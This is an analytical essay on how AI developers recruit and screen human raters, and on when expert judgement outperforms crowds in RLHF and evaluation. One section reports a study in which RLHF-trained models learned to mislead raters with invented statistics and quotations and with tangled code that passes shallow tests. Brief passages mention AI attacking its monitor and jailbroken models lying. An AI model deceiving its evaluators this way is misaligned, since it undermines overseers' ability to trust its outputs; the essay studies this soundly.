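Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of its global talent pool, a rate that bianet compares to the Ivy League's. At that rate, the 30,000 contractors hired in a year would imply between 1.5 million and 3 million applicants. That is possible for a short online application, but Mercor may also be counting several applications from the same person. A low acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality, because a vendor can choose only from the people who apply.

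Suppose a developer offers the ten specialists $250 an hour, gives everyone who applies a test that measures skill perfectly, and hires only the top scorer. If the value of a specialist's time rises with skill, the developer hires Eva, who scores 70, because the five better judges never applied. If skill and the value of time are unrelated, the developer hires Jun, who scores 95. Screening is most useful when the best people have applied, so a vendor cannot count on it to make up for their absence.

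A real test can underrate the best candidates, because the person who writes a quiz's answer key may know less than they do. If the key followed the kidney guideline, the woman who ran the trial would lose a mark for recommending a biopsy. An interviewer can correct such a mistake if they know enough to recognise a good reason for an unusual answer. It takes considerable expertise to tell the best specialist in a field from a competent one.

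Screening can also put people off applying. *Recruitment and Selection in Organizations* (Alonso, 2014) models job seekers who weigh the burden of a hiring process against the wage and their chances of being hired. At a 2% chance of success, someone would have to complete Mercor's 20-minute application 50 times on average to get one job, which would take nearly 17 hours. An eminent doctor should have much better odds, but she will only expect them if she trusts the automated interview to measure her ability accurately.

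In Alonso's model, a more accurate interview can discourage applications, so much that an employer may prefer a less accurate one. Neither kind of interview would recruit an expert who was never going to apply, so somebody has to contact her.

### A degree as a stand-in for expertise

A degree is the easiest sign of expertise for a vendor in a hurry to check. For *Expertise as Proxy*, Pota interviewed raters whom platforms such as Surge AI and Outlier classed as experts. Pota reports that developers and platforms define an expert as someone with a master's degree or doctorate in a relevant subject. That definition covers most credentialed specialists and sets no higher bar for top experts.

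A degree works reasonably well as a minimum requirement, but it cannot rank people who all have the same one. Ana and Jun might hold identical degrees even if Jun judges nearly twice as many hard cases correctly.

Pota found that platforms grant the title of expert opaquely and revoke it arbitrarily. The interviews also suggest that the title means less in some subjects than in others. Pota thinks that rating work reduces expertise to remembering facts in the humanities and social sciences, where good scholars disagree about the answer. In creative fields, Pota thinks it reduces creativity to credentials, and a degree is a poor guide to the quality of someone's creative work. Pota also argues that developers use the label of expert mainly to make their chosen answers look legitimate, rather than to improve the model. Interviews with raters are weak evidence for that, because raters rarely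 see what a developer does with their judgements.

Some projects select experts for more than their degrees. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a test of how well language models work in Russian, considered education, professional experience and familiarity with language models. Its experts included acclaimed screenwriters, lawyers with substantial practices and early-career scientists with publications. It also preferred candidates who had helped to create training data before. Such people need less instruction, but this preference favours them over a leading scientist who has never done this kind of work.

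Developers have also chosen workers by measures unrelated to subject expertise. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers mainly hired Americans with "master" status on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, according to Chalkidis. Amazon grants this status for past work on the site. The researchers then selected the most prolific workers, and said that they did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of quality. Speed and enthusiasm make people prolific, but so does having plenty of free time. A top expert with only two hours a week to spare would have ranked low, however good her judgements were.

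### Does higher pay attract abler applicants?

Field experiments on real jobs can show whether better pay changes who applies. In 2011 the Mexican government was recruiting 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used the drive to test the effect of wages. According to J-PAL's summary, *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, the programme chose 65 recruitment sites at random to advertise a wage of 5,000 pesos a month, then about $500, while the other 41 advertised 3,750 pesos. All 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam.

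Applicants at the higher-wage sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test, or nearly three points on the usual scale, and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs. We would expect this if more able people's time is worth more. They were also slightly more conscientious and motivated by public service, so there was no sign that better pay attracted people who cared only about money.

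Higher pay also raised the share of people who accepted the job by about 15 percentage points, from 42.9% at the lower wage. Each extra ten kilometres between home and work reduced acceptance by 2.7 points at the lower wage but had almost no effect at the higher wage. The extra money made up for a long commute, and it might also make up for monitoring software.

Dal Bó and colleagues put the elasticity of labour supply at about 2, meaning that a 1% rise in pay brings in about 2% more workers. For an employer that pays everyone the same hourly wage w, one extra hour of work then costs

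w × (1 + 1/elasticity)

When the elasticity of labour supply is 2, an additional hour of work costs one and a half times the wage. Adding Ines and Jun cost $5,100 an hour each when the rate was $1,500, or 3.4 times the wage, because a moderate pay rise attracts so few top experts.

The Mexican results probably carry over to vendors' ordinary recruitment. If so, the recent fall in raters' pay may be gradually lowering the quality of applicants, even if there are still plenty of them. It is much less clear that the results apply to top experts. The programme recruited through community colleges, and its applicants had last earned an average of 4,276 pesos a month, which lies between the two advertised wages. For a typical applicant, the lower wage meant a pay cut and the higher one a rise. Raising an offer from $100 to $250 an hour might make no difference to a law partner, because she earns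 far more than either.

The experiment also measured intelligence and personality, but not professional judgement or how well the recruits did their jobs. An extra three IQ points could make little difference to how well someone decides whether a kidney patient needs a biopsy.

In a second experiment, reported in *How Wage Announcements Affect Job Search*, Belot, Kircher and Muller randomly assigned wages to pairs of otherwise similar vacancies in many professions. The better-paid vacancies attracted more interest, but some job seekers who saw both showed interest only in the lower-paid one. This fits a theory in which people expect more competition for better-paid jobs. A high advertised rate could therefore deter good raters who underestimate themselves. Top experts presumably know how good they are, but they may ignore an unusually high rate because they suspect a scam. People have told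 Sara Kubik, the lawyer who works for Mercor in slow months, that the company is one.

### Able people with time to spare

Some raters may be excellent scholars whose field had too few permanent jobs. Suppose 100 people finish doctorates in history, 40 of them are excellent, and universities have 15 permanent jobs to offer. Even if every job goes to one of the 40, 25 excellent historians have to find other work, and the real number would be higher because hiring committees make mistakes. A vendor that offers these people flexible work at a good rate may recruit historians who are as able as many professors.

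Biologists with doctorates also face more competition for academic posts than doctors do for clinical ones. This may help explain why OpenAI found hundreds of people to answer the expert questions that The Information described. In the arts, the pay may be high enough to interest almost anyone. Mint reports that Mercor offers poets up to $150 an hour, which very few poets can earn by writing poems.

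People also become available for reasons unrelated to their ability. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 34% of respondents reported a disability, and interviewees described taking remote work because of illness or caring responsibilities. One moved from a campus job to online work after catching COVID three times. A vendor that rejected such people because they were available would miss out on good judgement.

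During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers complained that the quality of data from Mechanical Turk had fallen, and some blamed people who had just lost their jobs. Gureckis, in *Mechanical Turk*, doubted that these newcomers were less able. An unemployed bartender or Broadway actress, he argued, is probably quite good at most complex mental tasks and might improve the pool. He thought it more likely that a greater share of workers now needed the money and had learned to finish tasks as fast as possible. Financial pressure can make an able person careless, which a vendor can address by allowing more time per task.

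This is a good argument about ability, but top experts also need experience. A historian three years out of her doctorate may reason as well as anyone in her field, but she hasn't spent 20 years in the archives. In experimental science and medicine, the relevant experience often requires access to a laboratory or hospital, which is hard to get without a job there. A doctor as intelligent as the woman who ran the kidney trial would never have had the chance to run it without a research post.

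Retired experts have that experience and usually have more time than their working colleagues. Yet only 3% of the raters Oxford Economics surveyed gave retirement as their main activity, and only 2% were aged 65 to 74. Some retired experts may not want the work or may not know about it, and vendors' rules exclude others. For example, a surgeon who let her licence lapse after retiring last year could not join Mercor's pool for doctors, even if younger surgeons still consult her on their hardest cases.

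## What is lost when the rater knows less than the best

Many people who accept rating work are capable, but few have a top expert's experience. How much this harms a developer depends on the kind of mistakes they make. A tired rater who misreads a question makes a random error, which doesn't make the next rater more likely to get the question wrong. A kidney doctor who trusts a guideline that doesn't fit the patient makes a shared error, because most kidney doctors would trust it too. Adding raters is a cheap way to remove random errors, but it doesn't remove shared errors and can make them worse.

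### What a majority can fix

Suppose five raters compare the same two answers without consulting each other, and each has a 30% chance of picking the worse one. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are wrong. The probability that exactly k of the five are wrong is

C(5, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(5 − k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of five. This comes to 13.2% for three wrong raters, 2.8% for four and 0.2% for five, so the majority errs about 16% of the time. One rater working alone errs nearly twice as often.

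Now suppose the worse answer contains a fluent mistake, and each rater has a 70% chance of falling for it. The raters still work separately, but they have the same gap in their knowledge. By the same calculation, a majority vote of five raters picks the worse answer about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single rater.

| Chance that one rater is wrong | Majority of 5 is wrong | Majority of 25 is wrong |
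|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |

Taking a majority vote helps if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong, and hurts if each is more likely to be wrong. A modest gain in knowledge can therefore matter a great deal when raters err about half the time. Replacing raters who err 60% of the time with raters who err 40% of the time cuts the error rate of a 25-person majority vote from 85% to 15%. Replacing raters who err 30% of the time with raters who err 20% of the time cuts it by less than two percentage points. A developer that can afford 25 raters per question would therefore gain little from better raters on most questions, but would badly need them on the few where ordinary raters err about half the time.

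It is hard to identify the few questions that most raters get wrong, because the rate at which raters agree doesn't distinguish them. Two raters who each independently err 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions give the same verdict 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and so do two raters who each err 70% of the time. Agreement can also rise because one rater defers to another. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, had people check research reports written by AI, and noticed in a pilot that a second checker from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised their agreement without improving their accuracy.

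A real batch of work mixes both kinds of question. Suppose 80 of 100 comparisons are ordinary ones, where each rater errs 30% of the time, and 20 are traps, where each errs 70% of the time. A single rater gets 38 wrong on average, a majority of five gets about 30 wrong, and a majority of 25 gets about 21 wrong. Adding more similar raters cannot bring the average below 20, because the remaining mistakes are on the traps.

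Developers often pay for only one judgement per comparison, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT, so there may be no votes to count. The reward model instead pools judgements across comparisons by fitting one set of scores to thousands of choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a false answer that 70% of raters would pick over the true one scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher. Random errors do less damage. If raters err at random 30% of the time, the true answer still leads, but by only 0.85 points, compared with 2.9 if they erred 5% of the time.

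The last stage of training can turn a 70% majority into a near certainty. The developer sets the weight, β, of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the model can write only these two answers and starts out equally likely to write either. Training that reaches its optimum multiplies the starting odds of the false answer by exp(0.85/β). If β is 1, the trained model writes the false answer 70% of the time, as often as raters preferred it. If β is 0.25, it writes the false answer 97% of the time.

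### Which judgements need an expert

A rater can be mistaken only about a question that has a right answer, so it matters what a developer wants its raters to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles for raters, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In extension, raters judge answers on behalf of the system's designers, who don't have time to judge them all. A good rater predicts what the designers would say, and they can overrule her. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Their screening test fits that aim, since it favoured candidates who agreed with them. A top expert has no special value in this role unless the designers want to defer to her.

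When raters serve as evidence, they supply something the designers don't know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medication is correct, in which case Coyne would choose raters for their expertise. It may also be what a community finds offensive. The obvious source for that is a representative sample of the community, in which a professor of linguistics counts no more than anyone else.

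When raters act as an authority, they decide how the model should behave, much as a small legislature would, and the designers have reason to comply even if they disagree. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a position on who won the 2020 American election or decline to answer. He wants these raters chosen at random because their authority comes from representing the public.

A single comparison can involve all of these roles. When a model advises the woman with the rare kidney disease, whether she needs a biopsy first is a question of fact. How warmly the answer should address her is mostly up to the developer, and the public should arguably decide whether a model should give this kind of advice at all. A rater who picks the better answer overall gives one verdict on everything, so the rater's preference for a warm tone can count against recommending the biopsy.

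Coyne recommends splitting the judgement into parts and choosing raters separately for each. That would need more raters and more computation, but it would save experts' time. A kidney specialist would only have to judge the medical advice, which might take her ten minutes instead of an hour.

If Coyne is right, the absence of top experts matters mainly when ratings are used as evidence about facts. This covers most of the professional work that developers now hire specialists to judge, though a good deal of what people ask chatbots for falls outside it, including the short story about the bear and the seal. Some professional questions need separate treatment because even experts don't agree on the answers.

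### Where a crowd is good enough

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues made an early case for cheap raters. They paid people on Mechanical Turk to do five text-labelling tasks, including judging how similar two words are, putting events in order and deciding which sense of a word a writer had used. The paper reports high agreement between the workers' labels and existing expert labels on all five tasks.

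We would expect this from the arithmetic. Any fluent speaker knows enough to do these tasks, so each speaker's mistakes are probably mostly random, and adding a few more speakers will correct them. But the workers were labelling ordinary text, not judging answers from a model that training had pushed towards whatever people approve of.

In machine translation, crowd raters can become less useful as the systems improve. Anyone can spot a garbled sentence, but a rater has to know both languages well to notice when a fluent one gets the meaning slightly wrong. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warns that the research supporting the use of crowd workers tested older, weaker systems, and that its findings may not carry over to better ones.

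In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators score the same news translations, some by machines and some by people, from 0 to 6. The translations came from a 2020 competition, with ten sets for each language pair. A separate group of professionals marked every error they could find, which produced a more detailed ranking to check the other two groups' rankings against.

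For Chinese-to-English translation, the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second. The crowd workers ranked them second and seventh, and put first a machine system that the professionals ranked seventh. The crowd's scores for those three ranged only from 5.03 to 5.11, so their exact order may be partly due to chance. But only the professionals scored both human translations clearly above every machine system, with 4.29 for the lower-scoring human translation and 4.03 for the best machine.

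One of the English to German sets was a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as much as they could, changing its words and sentence structures but not its meaning. The professionals ranked it third, above every machine, while the crowd workers ranked it fifth, behind two machines. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. If so, this is an error that crowd workers share. The crowd also distinguished less between good and bad translations. Its scores for the ten sets ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide.

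Some expertise did not guarantee better ratings. The competition's official English-to-German raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked the paraphrased translation last of ten. They used a different scale and covered less than half of the text, so the method may partly explain the result. The comparison is also partly circular, because professionals produced the ranking that served as the standard. If translators have a taste that readers don't share, the comparison would treat that taste as correct.

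The translation systems in this experiment are now six years old, and the finding that they fell well short of human translators is out of date. The finding about raters probably matters more now that machines translate better. Six professionals scored each language pair and produced a better ranking than the crowd workers, who numbered 276 for German and 70 for Chinese.

### Training that makes mistakes convincing

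In the translation experiment, raters only scored existing work. Their weaknesses can do more harm when a model trains on their choices. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how much harder a model's mistakes became to spot after such training.

In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people on Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, another small model wrote programs, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether each program worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

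The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One was trained on the judgements of people who assessed similar arguments without a time limit, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots' answers. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. Students in a pilot had usually run only two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated a reward model by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

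| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly changed how often the models were right. Across right and wrong answers, readers' error rate in the first row rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two options.

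A majority vote among readers would not have helped much either. If every wrong answer in the second row had fooled 70% of readers, a majority of five independent readers would have accepted 84% of those answers. The vote would have done better if some wrong answers fooled everybody and others fooled only a few people, but with that 70% average it would still have accepted at least 64%, however the mistakes were spread.

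The trained reading model misled people by inventing statistics and quotations that looked authoritative, and by arguing more consistently for wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model misled students with tangled code that they found hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests. In one example, its incorrect program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, although programs like it often failed the first test a student wrote.

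Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether the answers were actually correct. Those models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The experiment is weaker evidence that experts would have prevented the problem. Other readers with no special knowledge had set the answer key for the reading task, taking as long as they liked over the same passages. The raters in the experiment therefore lacked time more than knowledge, and an expert critic given three minutes might have done no better. Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different ability, but they recommend that someone do so.

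The models were also tiny by current standards. For programming, developers can now use the verifiable rewards Lambert describes, which are similar to Wen and colleagues' training on correctness. But no program can check whether a patient needs a biopsy, so a model that learns from doctors' choices could still learn to persuade doctors.

### Trained writers and ordinary readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared expert and non-expert readers. Writers with a Master of Fine Arts, the usual American degree for creative writers, were asked to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which. The readers were 28 writers with the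 degree, who never judged their own passages, and 516 other university-educated people recruited through Prolific, a site for finding research participants.

The table shows results for overall writing quality as odds ratios, which are the odds that an AI passage wins divided by the odds that a human passage wins. A ratio of 1 means no preference. Because one passage wins whenever the other loses, the ratio is the square of the AI passage's own odds, so a ratio of 0.13 means that the AI passage won about 27% of the time.

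| Readers | AI following instructions | AI also trained on the author's complete works |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 0.13 (AI wins 27%) | 1.87 (AI wins 58%) |
| Other readers | 1.82 (AI wins 57%) | 5.42 (AI wins 70%) |

When the AI only followed instructions, a reward model trained on the writers' choices would score the human passage 1.0 point higher than the AI passage, while one trained on the other readers' choices would score the AI passage 0.3 points higher.

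It is debatable whether the other readers were wrong. They barely agreed with one another about quality, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The writers scored 0.41. The other readers' low score looks more like varied taste with a slight average preference than a mistake most of them shared. In Coyne's terms, the answer depends on what the developer is asking for. These readers' ratings are evidence of what educated people enjoy reading, but the writers are a much better guide for a developer that wants prose to satisfy a literary editor.

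The second column shows that experts do not always reject AI writing. After the researchers trained GPT-4o on an author's complete works, the writers preferred its passages too, though by less than the other readers did. Part of the reason is that the writers' earlier dislike was tied to recognisable habits of AI prose. A detection program identified 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of the later ones. Of the earlier passages, the writers least liked those the program scored as most machine-like, while the other readers hardly minded them. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute some of this effect to clichés.

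All three models are from 2024 and have since been replaced, so the gap between the two groups could now be larger or smaller. The 28 writers also came from the group whose work they were judging, and may have liked it partly because they had learned to write the same way. They were credentialed specialists, but they did not include Annie Ernaux or Salman Rushdie, who are presumably the top experts on whether a passage captures their own style.

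### Did anyone ask for better raters?

In 2022, two recent graduates who hoped to found a supplier of highly skilled raters asked about 15 researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, whether they needed a new one. The answers put the graduates off. No lab told them clearly that human data was a key bottleneck. Many researchers were satisfied with existing vendors, particularly Surge AI, and some blamed their remaining difficulties on how slow and messy it is to work with people at all. If lay raters had been doing obvious harm, the researchers would probably have been more eager for better ones.

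The interviews did find some unmet demand. One researcher would have paid about three times as much for much better feedback, and their team had given up on collecting judgements of code quality because software engineers were too expensive. People at OpenAI who had trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web found it hard to get very competent workers for steady hours.

These conversations are reasonable evidence that vendors were good enough for alignment research in 2022, when models' mistakes were easier to see, but they are poor evidence about today. Vendors have since moved towards specialists, and are unlikely to have done so without demand from customers. Buyers may also fail to complain about raters' errors because they make the same ones. As Wen and colleagues point out, the arguments that fooled the raters can also fool a developer who checks a few answers by hand.

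### When specialists miss the mistake

The comparisons of translators with crowd workers, and of writers with other readers, are between specialists and outsiders, so they cannot show how much a developer would gain by replacing an ordinary specialist with a top expert. Huang and colleagues come closer to answering that, because everyone who checked their reports was a specialist.

Researchers recruited doctoral students in fields such as public health and control theory, each of whom had published at least one paper as lead author on the relevant topic. The students proposed research questions, AI tools wrote long reports in answer, and each student picked the reports they felt most confident checking. Among the claims to check, the researchers hid 120 in which they had planted an error and 23 that they knew were correct.

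Working without help, the students judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, getting about 87 right and 56 wrong. Even if they misjudged every sound claim, they also misjudged at least 33 of the planted errors. They were working in their own specialties and knew that their full pay depended on passing a hidden test.

Much of the trouble probably came from the effort of checking rather than from ignorance. In their pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a difficult claim could take hours to check and that people's attention faded over a long report. In later rounds, the students saw an AI checker's verdict and reasons before deciding whether to change their own. In the first of these rounds, the AI helped them correct 22.4% of the hidden claims and misled them on 2.8%. After three rounds, with better AI checkers each time, their accuracy reached 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from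 seeing the same claims repeatedly, but a student who can recognise a good correction must already know a lot about the subject.

Huang and colleagues deliberately chose students. They write that in pilot checks, more senior researchers such as faculty were "often less attuned to fine-grained details despite strong broad expertise". This is the most direct objection to the idea that top experts would make better raters. It is plausible because a student may have read the relevant papers last month, while her supervisor may have read them five years ago or only heard about them.

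It is also a single remark with no numbers to support it. Seniority is a poor measure of who knows most about a particular question. In the same pilot, a specialist in one branch of language-model research was slower and made more mistakes when checking a report on a neighbouring branch. A famous professor who runs a kidney department might do worse on some questions than one of her own junior doctors. A lab that recruited by fame could pay $1,000 an hour and get less accurate judgements.

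Planted errors are useful for catching careless checking, but they don't measure well what a top expert adds. Huang and colleagues designed theirs so that the people planting them would need little knowledge of the field. Such people would not think to plant an error that only a top expert would catch. A test like this therefore tends to favour patience and recent reading over deep knowledge.

Questions that later events settle would make a fairer comparison. Before the results of a drug trial come out, a lab could show the same pairs of answers about the drug to ten of the most trusted kidney doctors and ten ordinary ones, leaving out anyone who had seen the data. Once the results were out, the lab could count the questions that most of the top experts got right and most of the ordinary doctors got wrong. On the other questions, it could get much the same verdict by asking more ordinary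 doctors.

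## When the experts themselves disagree

The results of a drug trial eventually show whose predictions were right, but many questions on which developers want expert help are never settled this way. Philosophers still disagree about free will, and a lab that funds one research project over another rarely finds out what the rejected project would have discovered. When there is no known correct answer, a developer can only compare raters with one another, and raters can agree and still be wrong.

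### Questions that never get an answer

In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares how well people can evaluate different kinds of research. The easiest kind to evaluate aims to raise a single number, such as a model's score at predicting internet text. Ordinary science is harder, because someone has to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what it means. But scientists can run another experiment or check the mathematics, and recognised experts often end up agreeing. Carlsmith thinks people are worst at evaluating what he calls conceptual research, including philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where they think and argue until they reach a view but never find out whether it was right.

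His main evidence is how long disagreements last in these fields. He adds that researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, so anyone planning to match the top human experts has to specify "according to who". Finding better raters is difficult for the same reason, because people in a divided field may trust different experts.

Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that AI can do conceptual research. He finds current models decent at philosophy and points out that feedback on an argument doesn't have to wait for an experiment. Some conceptual questions also become testable, as early theories about deceptive AI did once models were capable enough to study. Cooper, who works on conceptual reasoning at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is worried because there is no obvious precedent for reasoning about AI more capable than any human, and because people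 may have to get some decisions right the first time.

Choosing research projects combines both kinds of question. *rTaste* (2026), a test of AI research agents, describes research taste as judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the outcome. Experts often disagree about this. For *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students who had reviewed for conferences compared each pair of proposals, and could call a tie. On the closer pairs, all three agreed between 6.7% and 11.7% of the time. Three people choosing at random between a win, a tie and a loss would all agree 11% of the time.

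On pairs with a clearer difference in quality, all three agreed about 30% of the time. The paper takes the low agreement on the closer pairs as a sign that the differences were subtle. That is plausible, but unreliable judges would have produced the same figures.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton tried to get more reliable judgements of this kind in *TASTE* (2026), a paper from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. It tests whether AI models can predict experienced researchers' preferences among AI safety research proposals.

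Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One proposal would test whether an AI can attack its monitoring system more successfully if it sees side effects such as delays. The raters were ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. They came from MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, a research centre. Baig and colleagues paid them "at professional rates".

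Four researchers scored each proposal from 1, for typical AI output, to 5, for the standard of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. They then split into two pairs, which each spent an hour discussing the same 15 proposals before revising their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each rater's preferences with those of the other pair, so a rise in agreement could not come simply from two partners persuading each other.

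| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Chance alone would give 50%, so the researchers hardly agreed at all before discussion, and overall they agreed slightly less afterwards. Agreement rose only for strongly confident judgements. The 68% figure comes from 58 of the 285 comparisons made after discussion. Even if all 58 were independent, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way.

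For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one rater was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They used each proposal in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. The scores of researchers from the other discussion pair matched that rater's preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the others did little or no better than chance. Part of the gap looks fixable, because models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the original question. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

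Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause, so the figures depend on a model's reading of the transcripts. About a third were problems that a conversation can often fix: one researcher had misread the proposal (17%), both found the text confusing (6%), or one did not know about relevant earlier work (9%). Another 44% were harder to settle. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they disagreed about how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. A further 5% concerned how far a proposal answered the question, and the rest were miscellaneous.

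In one case, a researcher liked proposal A, a plan to check whether jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training) leave detectable traces. She saw it as a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal, citing research in which jailbroken models sometimes lied. "If you think A is nicer, I respect that", he told her. She eventually gave the two proposals the same score, but neither researcher changed which one they preferred. A more eminent colleague might have known whether someone had already done the first project, but it is less clear that eminence would help anyone decide how much novelty should count.

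Baig and colleagues warn that ten researchers from two organisations may not represent the field and sometimes judged proposals outside their own areas. In the final test, one researcher's preferences decide 38 of the 92 pairs and another's decide 27, while four researchers decide none. Keeping only strongly confident judgements gives more weight to people who are often confident, whether or not they are good judges. After discussion, the researcher who decided 38 pairs agreed with the other two judges on 62% of her strongly confident judgements, compared with 59% of all her judgements before discussion.

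The test also provides little evidence about top experts. Baig and colleagues asked the raters to judge as if they were mentors on Anthropic's fellowship programme, whom the instructions describe as experienced full-time researchers. Baig and colleagues did not report what actual mentors thought of the 135 proposals.

### What an agreement rate can tell a developer

The 77% measures how often researchers agreed with each other, though Baig and colleagues describe it as an estimate of human accuracy. Two raters who each independently pick the better proposal 87% of the time would agree 77% of the time, but so would two who each pick it only 13% of the time. Raters who like the same techniques could also agree that often, even if neither proposal were better.

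Even if the labels are right 87% of the time, a judge who was always right would score only 87% on the test. A model that had learned the raters' shared habits could score higher. If a future model beats the 77% figure, it may be better than the researchers at choosing projects, or it may only be better at imitating them.

Some agreement also happens by chance. Cohen's kappa is a common correction:

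κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction for chance matters most when nearly every item deserves the same label. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, had two reviewers label 200 actions. One labelled 197 correct and three uncertain, and the other labelled 192 correct and eight incorrect. They agreed on 95.5% of the actions, but two reviewers who used "correct" that often would agree on about 94.6% by chance, so kappa was only 0.17. The reviewers had different ideas of what counted as correct, and *DelegationBench* does not treat that label as a validated measure.

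In TASTE, each comparison has two possible outcomes, and chance agreement is about 50%. By this formula, 53% agreement gives a kappa of 0.06, 68% gives 0.36, and 77% gives 0.54.

Matching people's average scores can mislead a developer too. About 72% of researchers' scores in TASTE were 2 or 3, so a judge who gave every proposal 2.5 without reading any would be within half a point of that 72%. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) raises a similar concern that AI judges may reproduce the general pattern of a human panel's scores without consistently distinguishing stronger proposals from weaker ones.

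Low agreement is easier to interpret. In a separate exercise, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare proposals based on human work with proposals by AI, and each kind won about half the time. The researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, so they could have produced this result even if one kind had been much better. Baig and colleagues attribute the result mostly to noise, and think the researchers needed more time and a discussion stage.

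### One rater against nine

Suppose ten researchers compare two proposals, A and B, for testing a monitor, a program that watches an AI for bad behaviour. Nine prefer A. The tenth prefers B because she knows the monitor's developers trained it on the transcripts that A would use to test it. The monitor would pass because its training data included the answers.

Ten people make 45 pairs, and 36 of those pairs agree, so the agreement rate is 80%. If the developer drops any verdict that most of the other raters reject, it will drop the tenth researcher's, which is the only correct one, and agreement will rise to 100%.

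Such a filter would usually be right, though. Suppose each researcher independently judges an ordinary pair correctly 80% of the time. A lone dissenter will then appear on about 27% of ordinary pairs and will almost always be wrong. Now suppose that 2% of pairs hide a flaw like the one above, which each researcher has a 10% chance of spotting. Exactly one researcher will spot it in about 39% of those pairs. Over the whole batch, the filter is therefore right to discard about 97 of every 100 lone verdicts, but the other three come from the pairs where the developer most needed an expert.

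TASTE does not discard verdicts in this way. If the tenth researcher were strongly confident and scored the proposals two points apart, her preference could be counted as the correct answer, and her colleagues' disagreement would lower the estimate of human accuracy. But Baig and colleagues validated their filters by showing that the filters raised agreement. The instructions also told raters to focus on preferences "that an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with". A rater who follows this advice may hesitate to give a verdict she expects most experienced researchers to reject.

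Discussion could solve the problem, because the tenth researcher only has to mention the transcripts for the others to check whether she is right. This works best if she can point to a specific flaw, and less well if years of failed experiments have left her with a suspicion she can't easily explain. The others may also give way for bad reasons, as in the pilot by Huang and colleagues, where a second checker often deferred to the first.

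TASTE offers some evidence that discussion helps. When Baig and colleagues averaged the scores that the two partners had given before they talked, agreement with the other pair was 57%, compared with 68% after discussion. So the partners probably learned something from each other that averaging their scores would have missed. But these figures come from 44 and 58 comparisons, so the difference could be luck.

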